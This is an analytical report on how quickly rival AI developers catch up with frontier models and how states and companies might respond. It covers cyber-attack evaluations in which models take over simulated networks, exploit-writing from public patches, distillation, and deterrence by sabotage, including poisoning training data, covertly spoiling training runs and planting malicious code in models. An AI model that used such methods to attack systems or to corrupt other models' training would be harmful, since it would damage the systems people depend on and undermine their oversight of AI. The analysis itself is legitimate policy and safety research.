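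| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, as used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capabilities, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

Some of this disagreement comes from the benchmarks. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent in CAISI's evaluation and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93. On PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language that CAISI has not made public, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80. A test cannot show how far apart strong models are if they all score near the maximum, and Epoch AI warns that developers can also optimise for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks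 understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month gap nearly eight months.

Private tests can understate an open-weight model's abilities, because the outside companies that host these models sometimes run them badly. Poor hosting can't explain the PortBench result, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers after checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

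All these lags measure past catch-up. A follower that reaches February's level in June will not necessarily reach April's level in August, especially if April brought an unusually large jump. AISI gave this warning about its own result. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber capabilities. The lag may therefore have grown again since the spring, although Epoch and AISI used different tests.

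### Why the lead changes hands so often

GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when a Claude model overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

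The seven-week figure measures how long the leader has before any rival passes it. The follow-on lag, which is the time a given rival takes, can be much longer. Suppose four companies are chasing a leader. Each has the same chance of passing it on any day and would take six months on average. The first of them will pass the leader after about six and a half weeks on average.

Some changes of lead happen within one company, as when OpenAI's o1 took the record from its own o1-mini. Others are too small to be certain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ended o1's lead in March 2025 with 144.6 points to 142.7, and the margins of error overlap. The Decoder notes that the jumps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent.

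A public index also counts only released models. If a leader uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own immediately, a measured lag of four months means a real lag of seven. If both wait three months, the real lag is four months, and outsiders rarely know which case applies.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a model starts with access to one part and has to take over the whole network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had completed it before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

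OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Sixteen days is too short to copy a method and train a model with it, so OpenAI must have been working towards the same level at the same time, and secrecy at Anthropic would not have stopped it.

The companies behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 seem to have made the same leap at about the same time, perhaps because they had similar computing power and similar ideas about how to use it. AISI found that both models did much better than expected from earlier trends. This weakens the sceptical reading described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, in which GPT-5.5's similar benchmark scores and uneventful launch suggest that Mythos Preview was never much of a leap.

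The two models may not have been equal. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. Both models scored nearly perfectly on even the longest of AISI's short tasks, so those tasks could not be used to tell which was better. By the time AISI reported GPT-5.5's result, it had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. This version also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, that no model had finished before. Anthropic had therefore moved further ahead without announcing a new model.

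The open-weight developer Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. But it averaged only 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than five months old. The best American models had by then reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 vulnerabilities from the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average.

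The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against cyber misuse, so a competitor could collect few examples of them carrying out an attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights. Anyone with enough chips could then use their own machines to attempt, though less reliably, what one company's model could do in April.

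AISI's simulations have no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But the results suggest how long defenders have to prepare. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities. In June, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, and Epoch AI thinks AI is probably responsible.

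Security fixes can help attackers too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

### What computing power adds to a lead

Followers seem to need much less computing than leaders to train a model that scores about the same. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing for Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Better algorithms cannot explain the whole difference. If they cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, they would reduce it by a factor of only about 1.7 in the nearly six months between the two releases. Even if they cut it to a tenth each year, the factor would be about 3.

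Distillation, optimising for benchmarks, and learning from the leader's published results could explain some of the rest. Epoch also calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and Kimi K2.5 scores slightly lower. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that a competent follower can train a similar model within several months despite a shortage of chips.

Even a follower with the same model as the leader needs chips to run it. With a fifth as many chips, it could run only a fifth as many copies, whether for research, writing software or attacking networks. If its model were also less reliable, it would get even less done. Kimi K3 finished AISI's simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while one of the best closed models finished it in 6. With a fifth of the chips and a sixth of the success rate, the follower would complete about a thirtieth as many attacks, assuming that each attempt needs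 the same amount of computing on both sides.

A follower may be able to save chips by running a smaller model than the leader's. AISI found that the open-weight models it tested were much cheaper to use, at advertised prices, than the older closed models they matched. On tasks that both could solve every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Prices don't directly measure computing, because companies set their own margins. But Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year or less.

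How much the shortage matters depends on the use. A spy may need only one working attack on a common piece of software, because it can be reused. To automate a company's AI research, or a large part of an economy, a follower would need to run a great many copies of its model all the time. So a follower could match the leader's model within half a year but stay years behind in what it can do with it. Sytsma made the same point about data centres.

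### What would make the lags longer or shorter

A follower will tend to use the fastest route available. Suppose it could steal a model in one month, distil a similar one in four, or discover the method independently in seven. If the leader makes theft impossible, the lag rises from one month to four. If the leader also stops selling access, so that nobody can distil the model, the lag rises to seven. Better security cannot lengthen the lag further, because the follower is then working independently. Blocking only distillation would not lengthen it at all, because the follower could still steal the model in a month.

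Companies that were already working in parallel, as OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been in April 2026, start near this last stage. Tighter security and less publication should therefore do more to slow a follower that depends on other people's ideas than one with strong researchers of its own. The evidence on Chinese developers is mixed, and they may well be somewhere in between.

Research done by private AI systems could lengthen the lag in ways that ordinary security cannot. If AI systems make most of the discoveries, fewer employees will know the methods well enough to take them to a competitor. Rivals also cannot distil the leader's best research system if it stays private. The leader's private discoveries could then accumulate faster than rivals can find them, as Kokotajlo imagined. But followers will also have AI systems doing research. If an open-weight model half a year behind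 the frontier can do useful research, even a company with few experts could use it to catch up.

Chip controls slow a follower's experiments and training runs, and later limit how widely it can use the result. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Suppose a follower needs two months to learn how a breakthrough works and two more to train a model with it. Halving its chips might double the training time, raising the lag from four months to six. The controls cannot stop the follower from downloading an open-weight model, and they give it more reason to distil other models and look for efficient methods. Finding such methods would remove part of the delay.

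The lag between a breakthrough and rivals matching it would shrink sharply if a leading developer released its best model's weights or someone stole them. Theft becomes more likely as AI gets better at hacking, although defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. Selling more access to models would help rivals that train their own models on the outputs, and companies that lack practical experience would benefit if more staff moved between developers.

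A longer lag is not necessarily safer for the leader or anyone else. If strict secrecy and chip controls stretched it from four months to two years, the leader might have time to prepare an attack before its rival caught up.

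## What a state that falls behind may do

A state whose rival has just made a breakthrough can copy it, sabotage the rival's project or threaten to, rush out an unfinished system of its own, join forces with other followers, or negotiate. Copying is the safest choice, and it is enough if the follow-on lag (the time the follower needs to catch up) is shorter than the exploitation time (the time the leader needs to turn its breakthrough into a usable advantage). If the exploitation time is 12 months, a follower that will catch up in eight can keep working. A follower that needs 18 months has a year to act before six months of danger begin.

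A state that falls behind could narrow the gap by forming a coalition with other followers. If the leader has half of the world's AI chips and three followers have 20, 15 and 15 per cent, the three together have as many as the leader. But they would have to share their best methods, and the others might come to fear whichever member hosted the project. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a wider version, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, in which an international consortium would lead AI development. They note that policymakers have shown less interest in it.

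Sabotage slows the leader down instead. In the example, a six-month delay would be just enough to remove the danger. A follower three years behind would gain little from the same delay, but one only four months behind would end up two months ahead. The former leader would then have the same reasons for sabotage. Near-equals could therefore keep sabotaging each other in turn unless both agreed to slow down.

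### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all the research on their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

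A follower has reason to fear such a project because the resulting system might give the leader power over every other state if the leader keeps control of it, and might endanger everyone if the leader loses control. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the follower will not wait to find out which happens.

The follower could also interfere, starting with espionage to learn what to attack. Insiders could then tamper with training data, and hackers could covertly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, the follower could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that keep data centres running, then strike the data centres themselves with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes will probably be unnecessary.

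Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that the leader could protect itself. Burying its data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in. If the leader expects its rivals to disable any bid for dominance before it succeeds, it has no reason to make one, and the rivals have no need to sabotage anything. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that would postpone superintelligence.

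They propose several ways to keep this stalemate from leading to war. States would tell each other in advance which steps they might take and in what order. They would build large data centres far from cities, and prepare better cyberattacks so that they would not need missiles. Inspectors would help them distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a chatbot. The inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site complies. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

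*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay for RAND, argues that peace in the Cold War rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on both sides being able to. MAIM therefore lacks part of what makes nuclear deterrence stable. Still, wrecking a data centre leaves the victim's hackers and missiles intact, so the victim can do the same to the attacker. This gives a near-equal follower some reason for restraint, because it has a valuable AI project of its own to lose.

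### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the case for MAIM into three premises and gives his confidence in each. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the follower:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- In that case, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
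- In that case, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney treats as the chance that these pressures will slow AI development by six months or more. The same numbers also give the probabilities of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
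| China expects it, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

Under Delaney's definition of the second premise, a six-month delay occurs in both of the last two rows, so its probability should be 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is the chance that a delay occurs and leads to American restraint. In two out of five cases where the sabotage works, the United States refuses to back down. It might carry on in better-protected sites or retaliate, and war would be most likely in those cases.

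The result is sensitive to fairly small changes. If each premise were ten percentage points more likely, the result would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points less likely, 15 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM. As Delaney notes, American officials who expected China to attack and their own government to give in might choose not to race, which would leave China with nothing to sabotage.

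Near-parity matters most for the first premise. Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme. If Chinese AI stays almost as good, China is unlikely to lose its power. A government that expects to catch up within months, or to steal the leader's model, has little need for sabotage. If this lowered the first probability to 40 per cent, the final figure would fall to 14 per cent. A breakthrough that suddenly widened the gap could raise it again, especially if China lacked the chips to make full use of a copied model.

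China might also notice too late. Delaney thinks influential people there are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race towards superintelligence. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Russia also has less AI of its own to lose.

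### Unclear red lines, escalation and weak effects

Critics of MAIM doubt that a follower would know when to act. A leader can add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a confrontation. The handover of AI research to AI systems, which might seem a natural red line, is also happening gradually, as Anthropic's figures show.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a follower to have months or years to respond. Delaney notes that a threat can deter even when the line that would trigger it is vague. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably take more risks if it knew that no NATO country ever would. A follower could also begin with small acts of sabotage to show the leader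 where the line is.

Small acts of sabotage can warn the leading state only if it recognises them as sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so an attack may look like an ordinary failure. This makes retaliation less likely, but it also makes the attack less likely to work as a warning. Once leading states know that rivals sabotage training runs, they may also start to mistake ordinary failures for attacks.

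The more serious objection is that an attack could escalate. Data centres serve businesses and armed forces as well as AI researchers, so the victim may see an attack on a training run as the start of a wider war. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity. Fear of escalation may also lead the follower to hold back, particularly if the leader has publicly promised to retaliate. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack it.

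With remote data centres and better cyberattacks, sabotage would kill fewer people, but states would also have less reason to refrain from it, so it might become more common. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any such race is dangerous, but it does not follow that states must prepare to attack each other's laboratories.

Mazarr and his colleagues also think the attacks would achieve too little. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The threat might even encourage the leader to hurry, since a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it.

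Delaney replies that AI chips are still concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to damage. China could also plant malicious code in American models, or claim that it had. American generals might then refuse to rely on those models, which would lengthen the exploitation time without delaying the research. At the extreme, a nuclear explosion high above the United States could damage enough electronics to set AI back by years, though few leaders would expect to escape retaliation.

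The objection that sabotage has weak effects matters less between near-equals, because the state that is behind needs to gain only a few months. Cyberattacks are probably enough to do that, and a threat to use them is easier to believe than a threat to bomb another country's data centres. But the leader can make the same threat, so it is hard to see how the sabotage would end without an agreement. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own, and to be more willing to negotiate if China also limits itself.

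### Rushing out an unfinished system

A follower with a nearly finished system might deploy it early instead. Tan models this choice by comparing what a state gets from deploying first with what it gets if its rival does:

Payoff from going first = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Payoff from going second = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

*V* is the value of the prize, *S* is the share that goes to second place, and π is the chance that the deployed system is safe. *D* is the damage each side suffers if the system is unsafe, and *I* is the cost of deploying it. The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs and so drops out of the comparison. A state prefers to go first if

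(1 − 2*S*)π*V* > *I*

In the earlier example, deployment cost 10 and the system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If second place is worth nothing, a state deploys once the prize is worth 12.5, however much damage a catastrophe would do. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state can avoid the catastrophe by holding back. If the catastrophe would do 100 in damage, attacking first requires a prize worth 37.5, and that figure rises with the damage.

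Sharing the prize reduces what a state gains by being first. If second place gets a quarter, going first adds only half of the prize, and a state waits until the prize is worth 25. With an equal split, a state gains nothing by going first, so no prize is large enough to make it worthwhile.

The share has to be larger when a catastrophe would do more damage. In the earlier example, where the damage was 100, a 40 per cent share was enough to prevent deployments that harm the two states taken together. If the damage were 1,000, it would take 49 per cent. Tan's other remedy is to require a deposit from the developer, which it forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate. That might work for companies under one government, but there is no authority over two great powers that could hold the money.

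The follower can ignore the danger in deciding whether to go first only if both states' systems are equally safe, which seems unlikely when it is in a hurry. Suppose its unfinished system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and the leader's has an 80 per cent chance. Going first then adds 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and the prize must be worth 50 rather than 12.5 to justify it. If the damage were 1,000, the prize would have to be worth 350. The danger can therefore still deter a follower that is honest about its own system.

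Tan considers the opposite case, in which a state believes its own system is safer. If the follower gives its system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the leader's 70 per cent, it will deploy however small the prize, because it thinks it is protecting the world from its rival. The state that worries most about catastrophe may then be the quickest to deploy. Since people tend to trust their own engineers more than foreign ones, both sides could easily reason this way.

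### How much second place is worth

Tan assumes that second place is worth roughly nothing because the first state to deploy AGI will dominate its rival in every field. This assumption fits a follower several years behind better than a near-equal. AI developers have usually matched each other within months, and a nuclear-armed follower could still defend its most important interests. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) even allows for a second-mover advantage, in which the follower benefits from the leader's efforts.

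Mazarr doubts that there will be a single finish line. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. In some fields, such as biology, he thinks the systems are too complicated for greater intelligence to bring proportional gains. Even real advantages may take years to show, because researchers have to validate discoveries and factories have to make new products.

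He may be too confident about this. Claude Mythos Preview did much better at cyberattacks than earlier trends suggested, so progress in a single field can be sudden. But OpenAI had a comparable model 16 days later, which supports his view that second place will be worth something. However, Sytsma's simulations suggest that a follower could keep up with the leader's models while falling further behind in income.

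A state that has fallen behind acts on what it believes second place is worth, so politicians who say that whoever wins AI wins everything make it more likely to deploy early. Tan also thinks a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In his equations, a disaster that cut confidence in safety from 80 to 40 per cent would raise the prize needed to justify deployment only from 12.5 to 25. A disaster could have a larger effect if it persuaded both governments to talk.

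### Models of racing and pausing

Tan's result depends on a further assumption, that the rival will deploy if the follower does not. Abraham and colleagues leave this open. In their model, two equal countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. The first to develop it gets a prize *A* and the other gets *B*. If one country accelerates alone, the slower one still has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost *c*. Each country accelerates whatever the other does if

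(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 16. With a shared cost of 10, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate and expect 50 each, although they could expect 60 each if neither did. With a cost of 30, they face a coordination game, in which each prefers the normal pace as long as it trusts the other to keep to it. Raising *B* to 60 cuts the left side to 8, so a cost of 10 is then enough to make cooperation stable.

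If the other country is already accelerating, the shared danger exists whatever a country does, so it doesn't affect the decision, as in Tan's analysis. But a country that accelerates while its rival is holding back creates that danger and has to take it into account. Tan's conclusion therefore applies only to rivals that have already given up on restraint.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, earning some income from AI in the meantime. Suppose the cost is 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, cooperation is stable when the normal pace earns at least 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 6 more. A breakthrough that makes AGI look close could therefore end restraint that had worked for years.

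Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In Root's basic model the two countries sabotage each other, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will make it unnecessary. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the competition worse, while a growing danger of misuse or loss of control could make cooperation possible. Root's summary does not link mutual sabotage to the size of the capability gap, but the danger seems greatest for near-equals, since each has a project worth attacking.

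Only the moratorium model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the decision to race depend partly on the capability gap. Each state can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system completely safe. Racing gives it a speed advantage over a rival that pauses. The table shows what the model's formulas imply if the winner takes everything and small differences in capability matter a great deal. The percentages in the headings are the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

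| Harm from catastrophe (a safe win is worth 1) | 50%: exact equality | 75%: clear lead | 95%: large lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Only the follower races |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Both race | Only the follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause | Both pause |

Equal rivals race if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be no greater than the benefit of winning. If they put the harm above about 1.6 times that benefit, a mutual pause becomes possible, but only if each trusts the other to keep to it. At about 8.9 times the benefit, pausing becomes the better choice even if the other side keeps racing.

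A breakthrough that turns an even contest into a 75–25 one can either rule out a mutual pause or bring one about, depending on how harmful a catastrophe would be. At a harm of 2, the follower gambles because it will probably lose if it plays safe, and the leader has to race to stay ahead. At a harm of 5, both pause, because the leader is far enough ahead to pause whatever the follower does, and the follower is too frightened of catastrophe to gamble while the leader pauses.

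Roussel and colleagues say that the temptation to race peaks when states are neck and neck, but their formulas suggest that a modest gap is more dangerous than none. When the states are exactly equal, a mutual race is the only stable outcome if the harm is below about 1.6. That threshold rises to about 3.1 if the leader has a 79 per cent chance of winning.

A pause is also easier to sustain when second place is worth more. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, equal rivals can sustain a pause once the harm exceeds 0.8 instead of 1.6. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause easier to sustain, because a state has less reason to take the risks of racing towards something that may be impossible.

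The "pause" in this model is more attractive than a real moratorium. One of the two states still wins the full prize after pausing, and its system is certain to be safe. A real pause might last for decades and leave the safety problem unsolved. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 to 2025. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good, or five times as bad.

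### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that promises alone would not create enough trust, so he also calls for better intelligence on the rival's progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. By this he means hiding, dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure so that no first strike could destroy it. He also wants society to be able to withstand cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control.

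Mazarr would protect data centres so that rivals have no reason to attack them. This is nearly the reverse of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which keeps data centres vulnerable so that rivals can stop a dangerous project. Mazarr's plan suits near-equals well, since a follower that can survive an attack and expects to catch up has little reason to strike first. But fortified data centres would alarm a follower that did not expect to catch up, because they would remove its last means of stopping the leader.

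Mazarr's plan depends on progress being gradual. If a sudden breakthrough gave one side a large lead, that side's promise of restraint would face the commitment problem. Delaney mentions one possible answer, which is for the United States to build into its AI models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have the models block any attempt to create a model without that rule. China would need some way to check that this had been done, and American leaders might not want to accept the constraint. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI could help states make binding commitments, but a follower needs reassurance before the leader has AGI.

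*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, however AGI arrives and whoever develops it first. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. A state can carry out much of the strategy without its rival's consent, a considerable advantage over arms control. For a follower, defences also lengthen the leader's exploitation time without an attack on anyone, though they are less useful against a weapon that nobody has thought of.

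### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these dangers directly. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported that the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The agreement also included a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

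On 10 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the two countries' dialogue on AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

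Talks like these can help most when both countries would rather hold back but neither trusts the other to do so. Comparing test results might also lead the two governments to similar views of the danger. The talks would help less if either government still thought winning was worth the risk. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The plans Bessent described include no limits on development, no inspections and no sharing of the winner's gains.

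The alert channel could still prevent mistaken retaliation. If an American training run failed for no clear reason a week after a breakthrough, officials in Washington might suspect Chinese sabotage, and the channel would give them a quick way to ask China before they retaliated. China would deny involvement whether or not it was responsible, so a call would help only if it came with evidence that American engineers could check.

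## Several AI companies with similar systems

Several frontier developers are nearly level, and instability between them mostly means pressure to race. When one makes a breakthrough, its competitors may cut short their safety tests, release a model before it is ready, hire away the leader's researchers or steal its work. The leader may also rush, to use its lead while it lasts, and may stop publishing its methods. A government may step in if the race goes badly enough or the breakthrough is important enough.

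Suppose a company has planned eight weeks of tests for a new model when it hears that a competitor will release a similar one in five. It can drop three weeks of tests or release second. If it drops them and the competitor finds out, the competitor may bring its release forward to week four. Each company would rather test properly, but only if the other does too.

### When a small lead ends a race

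Economists have studied similar races for patents. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a firm that has fallen slightly behind will give up. In its simplest model, two firms pursue the same patent, and one starts a little earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm alone, but if both keep going until one succeeds, both expect to lose money.

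The follower quits immediately, however small the leader's head start, even though it might get lucky and win if it stayed. The leader will be the first to have enough experience that continuing pays even against a competitor. From then on it will never quit, so the follower will have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start to save its money. Even a good chance of winning wouldn't keep it in the race unless it also had some chance of becoming the favourite.

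A follower can overtake the leader if the work has stages. Suppose firms must find a method and then turn it into a product worth 100. Developing the product costs 20 a year and takes two years on average. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, being the only firm with the method is worth 50, and being one of two is worth about 27. Finding the method costs 10 a year, with a success rate of 0.3 a year. While neither firm has it, searching is worthwhile because the expected return is 0.3 × 50, or 15 a year. Once one firm finds it, the other's expected return falls to 0.3 × 27, or about 8 a year, which is less than the cost of searching, so it quits. Even if experience helps the early starter search, the late starter can still find the method first and drive it out.

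A follower can also catch up before the leader notices. In another version of the model, each firm advances by one or two steps a round and learns only afterwards what the other did. Two steps in a round cost more than twice as much as one. The table shows what happens if the prize is 100, one step costs 5, two steps cost 12 and the leader has four steps to go.

| Follower's position | What the firms do | Leader expects | Follower expects |
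|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Both hurry | 26 | 26 |
| One step behind | Follower quits 96% of the time, leader hurries 54% of the time | 78 | 0 |
| Two or more steps behind | Follower quits, leader slows down | 80 | 0 |

A single step triples the leader's expected payoff. A bigger prize makes the leader more eager to protect its position, and with a prize of 200, a leader one step ahead would hurry 84 per cent of the time. If firms learn about each other's progress more quickly, a follower has less chance to catch up unnoticed. As the delay in learning approaches zero, a firm quits whenever it is behind. Secrecy therefore helps to keep a race going. *Preemption Games with Private Information*, which models races where each firm's progress is secret, finds that stronger patents do not necessarily lead firms to disclose more.

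AI companies that fall behind usually keep competing. DeepSeek did not give up when OpenAI released o1, and the top place on Epoch AI's index still changes hands often. Unlike the loser of a patent race, who gets nothing, a company in second place can still sell its models, and each new training method gives everyone another chance to overtake. More companies may quit if they fall too far behind to have that chance. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, suggests that SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, should probably give up and provide computing power instead. For companies that are nearly level, the better prediction from Fudenberg and colleagues' model is that both will hurry.

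### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams hurry by taking fewer precautions, whereas in the patent model hurrying only costs money. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

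The number *μ* represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When it is 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. The other important number, *e*, is the enmity between teams. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't mind which team succeeds safely when *e* is 0 and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

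Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level *s* slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ* for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* is *μ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is

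1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* at 2, the risk is 60 per cent. With two teams, it is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
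|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and more information about each other's capabilities. Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is in a close race has a reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader considers only the team in second place, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead has a 20 per cent risk of disaster, while one that is 0.1 ahead has a 90 per cent risk.

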